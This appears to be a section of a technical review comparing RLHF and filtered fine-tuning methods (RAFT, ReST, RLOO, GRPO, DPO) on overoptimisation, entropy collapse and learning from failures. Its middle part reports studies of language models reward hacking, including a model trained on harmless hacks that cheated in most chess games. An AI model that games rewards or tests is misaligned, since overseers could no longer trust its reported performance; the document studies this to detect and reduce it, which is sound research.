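### The gold reward model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a model is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a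 KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the change in gold score fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. The PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions with a run up to $n$ = 60,000.

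Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were little better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

At the same KL divergence, PPO had improved less than best-of-n and also overoptimised less. This doesn't make PPO safer, because KL divergence counts every change to the policy, including changes that affect neither score, and PPO needs a much larger KL divergence for the same gain in reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised.

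PPO and best-of-n looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. PPO began with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score, so a developer who could stop each method at its peak would have preferred PPO in this experiment, which used mostly default PPO settings. However, the gold model can't reveal errors it shares with the proxies, or cases where people's choices don't match what they want.

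The experiment did not include RAFT, ReST or REBEL. The best-of-n curve is the closest guide to RAFT, because $t$ exact rounds are equivalent to best-of-$n^t$. If the gold score peaked at best-of-64, RAFT at $n = 8$ would reach the peak in two exact rounds, and the curve would predict a gold score below the starting model's by the seventh. Real RAFT runs change the model much less per round, so they could take longer to reach the peak or stop before it.

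### Can people catch reward hacking by reading the data?

Dong and colleagues and Gulcehre and colleagues both argue that RAFT and ReST make reward hacking easier to control, because sampling and training are separate steps. Their argument relies on four premises:

1. The selected responses exist as a dataset before the model trains on them.
2. Whatever the model will learn to exploit is visible in that dataset.
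3. People who inspect the dataset will recognise it.
4. The developer will then remove the bad examples or fix the reward model.

RAFT and ReST make it easier to screen samples for reward hacking because the dataset exists before the model trains on it. A developer can also save PPO's samples, but the model has usually trained on them before anyone reads them. Screening is still possible in policy-gradient training. *Steering RL Training* describes an experiment in which a monitor flagged reward hacking during reinforcement learning and kept the flagged samples out of the gradient updates.

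A trick that exploits the reward model can spread within a few rounds, leaving little time to act. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's responses use a trick that the reward model always ranks first. At $n = 8$, the trick appears in 0.8% of the responses that RAFT selects. If the model learned to match the distribution of selected responses exactly in every round, that share would be 6% in the second round, 40% in the third and 98% in the fourth. Someone who read 100 selected responses per round would have a 55% chance of seeing the trick in the first round and would almost certainly see it in the second. Inspection can therefore catch a recognisable trick if the developer checks every round and stops when one appears.

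Overoptimisation is harder to recognise when no single response looks wrong. A response that is slightly too long or too confident may seem fine by itself, and the problem appears only as a trend across thousands of them. There may also be too many responses for people to read. A team could read the 2,048 responses that RAFT selected per round in its main experiments, but ReST generated about 16 million translations in one Grow step. At that scale a program has to do most of the checking, and it can make mistakes too.

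In the screening experiment, when the monitor knew the true answer, screening prevented reward hacking, and the model performed at least as well as one trained where hacking was impossible. Less accurate monitors still reduced hacking, but coding performance was worse when monitor accuracy was lower.

Even a perfectly screened dataset can teach a model to hack. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and co-workers prompted a model to exploit programming tests, removed the solutions that did so, and trained on the remaining honest solutions without the prompt. The trained model hacked more often. The training solutions were correct, but in half of the accompanying reasoning traces the model mentioned a test case, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests. The result shows that a model can learn something from the selected data that a check of the outcomes will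 not find. It doesn't show that RAFT and ReST have this problem, because they normally sample and train with the same prompt.

An inspector might also recognise a hack but leave it in because it seems harmless. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, researchers trained models on examples of reward hacking after filtering out dialogues with harmful advice. The models still showed other kinds of misaligned behaviour, and one tried to cheat in 94% of chess games.

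Gulcehre and colleagues also say that offline methods are less prone to reward hacking. Training on a fixed dataset limits the opportunity for it, since the policy can't keep generating new responses that the reward model overrates. But each Grow step does generate new responses, and they acknowledge that the risk of overfitting to the reward model increases with repeated Grow steps. They asked people to rate the finished models and found that the second Grow step's extra reward was misleading, which is a more direct test than reading the training data.

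### Best-of-n with a more cautious choice

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines whether best-of-n can use more samples without exploiting the reward model's errors. It measures those errors by $\varepsilon^2$, the mean squared difference between the estimated and true rewards on samples from the reference model. Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most $n$, so the mean squared error among selected responses is at most $n\varepsilon^2$. After $t$ exact RAFT rounds, the corresponding factor is $n^t$.

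The best possible guarantee depends on how well the reference model covers the target policy. Huang and colleagues use a milder measure of coverage than the largest probability ratio: the average ratio over responses from the target policy,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{target}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

For the optimum at $\beta = 1$ in the running example, this average is 1.65, while the largest ratio is 3.2. In the worst case, any method that relies on samples from the reference model and their estimated rewards falls short of the target's true reward by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Even with the best choice of $n$, the guaranteed bound on best-of-n's shortfall scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ instead of $\varepsilon$, which for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ gives 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n recovers the better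 rate if the largest probability ratio is also small.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the exponential weights of the RLHF optimum with weights that grow linearly above a cutoff:

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\Big(0, \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the optimum when a $\chi^2$ penalty, which punishes large probability ratios more severely, replaces the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$ in the running example, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.56 and 0.24. If the reward model mistakenly scored C at 5 instead of 2, C's probability would rise to 0.51. The same mistake would raise it from 0.32 to 0.90 under the RLHF optimum. Further samples only improve the approximation to this fixed policy, so they don't keep increasing the pressure on the reward model.

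Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, using the language model Phi-3-Mini to generate up to 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking a single sample.

| Reward model | Plain best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 |
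| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Caution helped with the weakest reward model and made no clear difference with the strongest. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for it but kept best-of-n at $n = 8{,}192$.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual ones, so they subtract its prediction error from the reward score before choosing the highest-scoring response. On GSM8K, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at $n$ = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%.

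The penalty also helped on benchmarks that the small network had not trained on, though it is unclear why. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, best-of-512 scored 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the penalty added. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the response with the smallest penalty scored 22.1%. The reward model was evidently harmful on these tasks, and choosing the most typical response was safer. That may work well when a question has one correct answer, but it could reject an unusually good essay.

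### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as models moved further from the reference model. Under loose constraints, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and got worse during the rest of a single pass through it.

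The PPO curve from the gold-model experiment fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve. The results therefore confirm the rise and fall but do not show which formula describes it better. Penalising length did not remove the decline, so the decline was not due only to the models exploiting a preference for long summaries.

IPO was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none with the largest model. Like REBEL, it uses a squared loss, but its target is the same for every pair, so a reward model cannot inflate it. The drop in REBEL's Arena-Hard score over later rounds suggests that a squared loss alone does not reliably prevent overoptimisation.

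### Which remedies have measured benefits

Direct evidence supports early stopping, provided the developer measures something better than the training reward. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, if true reward is a function of the proxy score, expected true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. A developer can then score a sample of responses with a trusted judge and calculate the best $n$. In tests with small proxies trained on a gold model's preferences, choosing $n$ this way avoided the decline in true reward, although for some proxies the best choice was not to optimise at all.

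The usual stopping rules for RAFT and ReST don't provide this protection. Dong and colleagues train until the reward levels off, and Gulcehre and colleagues continue each Improve step while the reward rises on held-out prompts. Both rules use the proxy score, which kept rising in the gold-model experiment after true quality had started to fall. Held-out prompts can reveal overfitting to the training prompts, but not errors that the reward model makes on every prompt.

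In the gold-model experiment, adding a KL penalty to PPO had no measurable benefit beyond that of early stopping. PPO stopped improving sooner with the penalty, but its gold score at a given KL divergence was no higher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Ensembles combine several reward models. Averaging four with independent errors divides the error variance by four, which in the normal example raises the quality of the best-of-64 winner from 1.66 to 2.10. If all four share half the error variance, the quality rises only to 1.84. Coste and colleagues (2023) reported that ensembles help mitigate overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

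Retraining the reward model between rounds suits RAFT and ReST, because each round produces a new batch of responses that people could label. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate the benefit by assuming that their PPO curve restarts with each new reward model. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages would then add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score, though they did not test this prediction. Retraining would not help with ordinary random error, which a new reward model would still have. Gulcehre and colleagues recommend retraining on human judgements of the latest policy's responses but leave it to future work.

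The most consistent measured benefit comes from using a better reward model. In the gold-model experiment, larger proxies and more comparisons delayed and reduced the decline. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the strongest reward models left little overoptimisation for a more cautious selection rule to correct.

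## What is lost by training only on the best responses

RAFT trains on one response per prompt and discards the rest. When it generates and scores $n = 32$ responses per prompt, it discards 97% of them. RLOO and GRPO learn from all the responses they generate.

### Two gradients from the same four samples

Suppose the reference model in the running example answers A, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2. If the policy has one logit per response, training on a response raises its logit by one minus its probability and lowers every other logit by that other response's probability. RAFT applies this update for C alone. RLOO computes the update for all four samples, multiplies each by the sample's advantage (−1, −1, +0.33 and +1.67) and averages the results.

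| Source of the update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, from the two A samples | −0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| RLOO, from the B sample | −0.04 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| RLOO, from the C sample | −0.21 | −0.17 | +0.38 |
| RLOO, total | −0.50 | +0.08 | +0.42 |
| RAFT, from the C sample only | −0.50 | −0.40 | +0.90 |

RAFT lowers B almost as much as it lowers A, although B scored above the group's average. In RLOO the C sample also lowers B, but the three samples that RAFT discards together raise B by more than the C sample lowers it.

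Over many groups RAFT raises B, because B is the best response whenever C is absent. RAFT's average first step is −0.44, +0.19 and +0.24, as calculated earlier. But its updates are noisier than RLOO's. Relative to the size of the average push, the variance of RAFT's push is about 6.5 times RLOO's on B and about 1.8 times on C, so RAFT would need that many times as many prompts to estimate each push equally well.

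### RLOO against RAFT in 2024

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the two methods with equal numbers of samples per prompt. They trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR summaries and on Anthropic's HH dialogues, and Llama-7B on the dialogues. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses to 1,000 test prompts with the dataset's own summaries or preferred replies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

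| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons. With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so at four samples only the TL;DR gap is clearly larger than chance would explain. RLOO with two samples per prompt also matched or beat the test reward of RAFT with four, using half as many generations.

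RLOO's average lead over RAFT fell from 5.3 points at two samples to 2.4 at four. This would be expected if RAFT's main handicap is the low quality of the responses it selects, since the better of two responses is often mediocre. Dong and colleagues had used 8 to 32 samples, but Ahmadian and colleagues did not test RAFT in that range.

RAFT also beat PPO in every column, but the PPO runs may have gone wrong. On the dialogues, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote replies of about 16 tokens, compared with about 60 for RAFT and RLOO with four samples.

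### Reward noise and stronger KL penalties

Dong and colleagues expected RAFT to tolerate noisy rewards because it uses only their order, and their test against PPO supported this. Ahmadian and colleagues instead argued that, because RAFT uses only the order, noise that changes the order does the most damage. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 to every reward, both RAFT and RLOO performed worse, but RAFT's reward fell far more than RLOO's at 3 and 5.

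In the running example, with two samples per prompt and no reward noise, RAFT raises C's logit by 0.09 on average. Noise of 1 reduces the increase to 70% of that, noise of 3 to 28% and noise of 5 to 17%, because the response RAFT selects becomes closer to a random sample. RLOO's average update doesn't change, since zero-mean reward noise also averages to zero in the gradient, but its individual updates become noisier.

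The two experiments are compatible. Dong and colleagues used noise of only 1, gave RAFT 32 samples and compared it with PPO instead of RLOO. In the dialogue runs by Ahmadian and colleagues, the rewards of test responses had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so noise of 3 or 5 outweighed the real differences between responses. RAFT therefore tolerates modest noise, but not noise large enough to scramble the ranking of responses.

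Ahmadian and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using two samples per prompt on the dialogues. At $\beta = 0.1$, RAFT and RLOO ended equally far from the reference model, but RLOO had the higher reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RAFT had a lower reward than RLOO and ended further from the reference model. Their explanation is that a strong penalty can change which response ranks first.

### RAFT++ and GRPO on mathematics

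With a verifier, the gap between the methods can almost disappear. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems with four samples per problem. Their version of RAFT keeps every correct response, so it is RFT repeated with fresh samples. They also tested RAFT++, which adds the probability ratio and clipping from PPO.

As in PPO, the ratio $\rho$ corrects for slightly stale samples. Because every response that RAFT++ keeps has a positive weight, the clipped objective reduces to maximising

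$$\min(\rho,\; 1+\varepsilon)$$

for each token. RAFT++ is thus close to GRPO with the wrong responses deleted and every correct one given the same weight.

The table gives accuracy averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
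| Plain REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT performs about as well as PPO on the Qwen model, and RAFT++ comes within 0.2 points of GRPO. RAFT++ needs the clip to improve on plain RAFT. With the ratio but no clip, training reward was lower than with plain RAFT, probably because the ratio gives the most weight to tokens whose probability has already risen. Ahmadian and colleagues had found clipping unnecessary because it rarely took effect. Xiong and colleagues suggest that these rare cases matter because they are where the policy has moved furthest.

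RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but after about 100 iterations its progress slowed markedly and GRPO overtook it. The slowdown coincided with a fall in the policy's entropy.

### Why entropy falls

Policy entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y).$$

Entropy is 0.94 for the reference model in the example, 1.10 for a model that gives each of the three responses equal probability, and zero for one that always gives the same answer. For language models, researchers usually calculate entropy for each next-token distribution and average over tokens. Entropy collapse is a fall in entropy to near zero early in training. A collapsed model keeps producing nearly the same solutions, so it learns little from further sampling.

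Xiong and colleagues found that entropy fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO on both models. When they raised the upper clipping limit on the LLaMA model from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, entropy stabilised and RAFT++ did better late in training.

Training on successes narrows a policy. For example, suppose a verifier accepts B and C and rejects A. The table shows how one sample moves the logits when a method trains only on successes or only on failures.

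| Method and sample | Chance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only, B sampled | 40% | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Successes only, C sampled | 10% | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Failures only, A sampled | 50% | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Average for either method | – | −0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 |

The average updates are identical, because raising the total probability of correct answers is the same as lowering the total probability of wrong ones. But the updates to C, the rarer correct answer, vary much more when training only on successes. Training on successes lowers C's probability every time B appears and raises it only when the model samples C. Training on failures raises it a little each time the model samples a wrong answer. The variance of the update to C is 33 times as large with successes only. In a real model, most correct solutions never appear in a batch, so each success lowers their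 probability slightly, and they get no update of their own to offset this.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on the optimiser. Adam, which most developers use, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a small but consistent gradient can move a weight as far as a large one. Training on a success slightly lowers the probability of the tokens that the model did not sample, and training on a failure slightly raises it. These side effects cancel when a group's advantages sum to zero, as in RLOO and GRPO, but accumulate when the model trains only on successes.

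In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the role of successes directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics, using all tokens, only those with advantages of zero or more, or only those with advantages of zero or less. The other tasks in the table are programming and following instructions.

| Tokens used | Entropy | Maths accuracy | Maths pass@64 | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, pass@64 |
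|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 55.3 |
| All | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 52.5 |
| Advantage ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 19.6 | 52.5 |
| Advantage ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 18.7 | 44.3 |

Positive advantages caused the collapse in entropy, and training on them alone left pass@64 on mathematics slightly below its starting value. But entropy fell almost as far with ordinary GRPO, which also trains on failures, so including failures doesn't guarantee that entropy will stay high. Entropy is a poor predictor of accuracy. In the same experiments, a higher clipping limit kept entropy at 0.54, but mathematics accuracy was 44.0%, one point lower than with ordinary GRPO.

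Part of the narrowing occurs with all these methods. On average in the example, B gains four times as much as C, so B's lead over C grows even though both are correct. An exact round of RFT would preserve their ratio, but small gradient steps do not. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang et al., 2025) proves a similar result for a simplified model of reasoning, in which each step is a transition in a tree. Without a KL penalty, RAFT, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO all eventually drive the probability of rare correct paths towards zero. Adding a KL penalty or removing easy problems helps preserve these paths. The proof uses exact average gradients, so it omits the sampling noise that makes training on successes alone worse.

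### Training only on failures

If the average gradients are the same, a model should be able to learn from its failures alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that it can. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems, sampling eight responses per problem and updating the model on either only the correct responses or only the wrong ones.

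| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures nearly matched GRPO on the first attempt and preserved the starting model's rate of solving a MATH problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training on successes lowered that rate by 5.7 points, and the trained model was already behind the starting model at four attempts. The AIME results are less reliable because the competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

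Training against a wrong response moves its probability to the alternatives, mostly to those that were already likely, so correct solutions gain if the model already gives them substantial probability. Once the model stops making a mistake, it no longer samples it, and the training against it ends. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the method as refining the model's existing knowledge. Their second experiment fits this description. Qwen3-4B can solve 94.5% of MATH problems in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length. After training on failures in its ordinary mode, it solved 94.0% in that mode, while training on successes brought no improvement.

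The last row of the table is Weighted-REINFORCE, which Decugis and colleagues propose. It gives correct responses a reward of 0.1 and wrong ones −1. According to their analysis, this is equivalent to a policy gradient with a constant baseline of about 0.91 on a 0-to-1 reward scale.

Failures can also enter through supervised learning. *NFT* (2025), short for Negative-aware Fine-Tuning, extends RFT in this way. If the old policy succeeds with probability $p$, its responses are a mixture of a distribution over correct responses, $\pi^+$, and one over wrong responses, $\pi^-$:

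$$\pi_{\text{old}} = p\,\pi^+ + (1-p)\,\pi^-, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi^- = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}} - p\,\pi^+}{1-p}.$$

NFT replaces $\pi^+$ in the formula with the model being trained, which gives an implied distribution over wrong responses. It then fits that distribution to the failures by maximum likelihood. In the example, $p$ is 0.5 and every failure is A, so the best fit makes the implied probability of A as high as possible. This happens when the model never answers A. The implied probabilities of B and C can't be negative, so the model can put at most 0.8 on B and 0.2 on C. With no probability on A, it must reach both limits, which gives exactly RFT's target using only failures. In practice, NFT also trains on successes.

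### When failures do harm

Giving failures too much weight can slow learning. Decugis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on programming problems, drawing 16 samples per problem and varying only the advantages. Their balanced baseline, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives results on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark.

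| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 42.3 | 52.2 |
| Successes only | 29.4 | 45.3 | 55.8 |
| Balanced (Dr. GRPO) | 37.4 | 53.6 | 62.5 |
| Failures at double weight | 35.7 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 58.0 | 68.2 |

The run trained only on successes used a clipped ratio, which makes it essentially RAFT++. It finished 8 points behind the balanced method on pass@1, a much larger gap than Xiong and colleagues found on mathematics. This could be because these runs lasted around 20,000 steps, which gave entropy far longer to collapse, or because some samples were up to 30 steps old.

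Doubling the weight of failures did no better than equal weight on this test. On an earlier version of the benchmark, it reached a similar score but took 40,000 steps instead of 20,000. Because of Adam's rescaling, too much weight on failures makes all the unsampled tokens more likely, whatever the prompt, and erodes what the model learned from supervised fine-tuning. Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with equal weight and favouring failures only if entropy collapses. Their method, FADE, does this automatically, but it also shifts weight between easy and hard problems, so the balance between successes and failures accounts for only part of its lead.

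Wrong answers are also less useful when the model has no correct answer to the same problem. If all four sampled answers are wrong, plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 makes all four less likely, and the freed probability may go to other wrong answers. GRPO gives such a group zero weight. Xiong and colleagues tested whether this explains GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE on the LLaMA model. Removing problems with only wrong answers raised reward more than any other single change. Removing problems with only correct answers and dividing rewards by their standard deviation each helped little. Reinforce-Rej, a version that removes both kinds of problem, scored 28.5%, compared with 28.4% for GRPO and 24.2% for plain REINFORCE.

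One result does not fit this explanation. Subtracting the group's mean reward should also give an all-wrong group zero weight, yet that change alone brought no improvement and increased the KL divergence. Xiong and colleagues suggest that subtracting the mean may be unstable. The ablation shows that removing problems with only wrong responses helps, but it leaves some doubt about why.

The starting model's ability may explain why Zhu and colleagues had more success training on failures. Their Qwen model already solved 63% of MATH problems on the first attempt, so probability taken from a wrong answer could shift to correct ones. The LLaMA model averaged 13% on its benchmarks. Even with a strong starting model, gains from training on failures may not transfer to other tasks. When Jin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems using only responses with non-positive advantages, its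 programming accuracy stayed at 3.6%, while GRPO on the same problems raised it to 12.4%.

Stale failures carry a further risk. In on-policy training, a response that becomes unlikely stops appearing. In a fixed batch it remains, and the gradient of its log-probability doesn't shrink as its probability approaches zero, so each pass can push it down further unless a clip intervenes. Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), which Arnal and colleagues proposed in 2025, reduces this pressure by lowering the baseline by a constant $\delta$. Yao, Chen and colleagues show what this adds to the loss:

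$$-\sum_i (r_i - \bar r + \delta)\log \pi_\theta(y_i) = -\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\log \pi_\theta(y_i) \;-\; \delta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i).$$

The extra term is ordinary fine-tuning on all the old policy's responses. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that this term keeps the model close to responses that the data cover. For the rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2, the mean is 0.75, and setting $\delta$ to 0.75 makes the weights equal to the rewards, so the failures get zero weight. With a verifier, this case is RFT. In a test on stale samples, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an average of 48.4% for AsymRE and 46.4% for GRPO over seven mathematics benchmarks, but AsymRE did worse on the three sets from the AMC and AIME competitions.

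A verifier's label can also be too coarse, because a response with a wrong final answer may contain many sound steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate reasoning that ended in wrong answers. The resulting model beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on AIME 2024, though it trailed a model trained on correct reasoning by 5–10% across benchmarks. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on failed attempts at general reasoning tasks scored 52.1% on such tasks, compared with 54.4% for one trained on successful attempts. On mathematics, which neither model had trained on, the model trained on failures scored 38.4% and the one trained on successes scored 35.4%.

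Lowering the probability of a whole failed response penalises its useful steps along with its mistake. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and it trains a separate model to supply them by writing plausible but wrong solutions.

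## How much fresh samples from the current model matter

Comparisons between filtered fine-tuning and policy gradients often combine two differences. GRPO learns from failures, and it draws new samples after almost every update, while RFT may sample only once. The table orders the methods by how often they resample. The GRPO figure comes from the counting experiment described below, and the others come from runs already described.

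| Method | When it draws samples | Draws in one run |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before training, often from another model | 0 |
| RFT | Once, from the starting model | 1 |
| ReST and ReST-EM | After fine-tuning on a large batch | 1 to 3 |
| RAFT | For each batch of 2,048 prompts | 10 to 18 |
| REBEL, on summaries | For each batch of 512 prompts | About 230 |
| GRPO | For each update | 300 |

How often each method samples from the current model is more a convention than a fixed property. REBEL's Llama-3 runs sampled only three times, and a developer can run RFT with new samples for every batch.

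### How a rare response becomes common enough to learn from

Suppose a good answer needs both a correct explanation and a clear example. The starting model produces each in 10% of its responses, independently, and the reward is the number of these a response contains. Then 81% of responses score 0, 18% score 1 and 1% score 2. A draw of 16 samples has only a 15% chance of including a response that scores 2, but about a 96% chance of including one that scores 1.

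Say the first draw has no response that scores 2, and the model trains on those that score 1. About half of them have the explanation and half have the example. If the model learns the two habits separately, it will show each one about half the time and both about a quarter of the time. A second draw of 16 will then have a 99% chance of including a response that scores 2. Getting the same chance from the starting model would take about 460 samples.

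This only works if the model generalises, because a model that memorised its training responses would show one habit or the other, never both. This also requires a reward for partial success. A verifier that accepted only complete answers would usually reject every sample in the first draw, and progress would then depend on transfer from other prompts, as in ReST-EM.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for DPO. Let $C$ be a coverage ratio like the one defined earlier, except that it compares how much the features of responses vary under each policy. Let $R$ bound the distance between the starting and target parameters, and let $\varepsilon$ be the permitted error. In the worst case, a method that learns only from the starting model's pairs needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ of them. DPO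 with fresh pairs in each round needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 3.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, the first method needs 100,000 pairs and DPO with fresh pairs needs about 3,600.

Both methods still need a first batch of about $C$ pairs, so resampling can't make up for a first batch that contains nothing useful. The proof assumes exact Bradley-Terry labels and log-probability ratios that are linear in a fixed set of features, which real networks only approximate. The analysis suggests using larger batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the aim is precision.

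### GRPO against RFT on a counting task

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry tested whether GRPO's advantage comes from its objective or from the problems it effectively selects. GRPO needs both right and wrong answers in a group to learn from a problem, so it learns mostly from problems of intermediate difficulty. If that selection explains its advantage, RFT should match GRPO when it trains on the same problems.

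Each problem gives a range of integers, some filters and transformations, and a final operation such as a sum or median. The answer is a single integer, which a program can check. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA on up to 100 problems, using three random seeds for each combination of method and problem set. RFT sampled only once, drawing 192 answers per problem from the starting model. GRPO drew eight answers to each of eight problems at each of its 300 updates.

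Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and the criterion for success before any training. A difference counted only if it exceeded twice the standard deviation across seeds and had the same sign on a harder test set. RFT's settings came from a search over 27 runs, whereas GRPO used one existing recipe, so the tuning favoured RFT.

The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems. The starting model scored 67.3%. The curated set contains the 73 mixed problems that the starting model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts.

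| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |
| Curated, three rounds of RFT | 70.1 | 77.8 | 7.7 |

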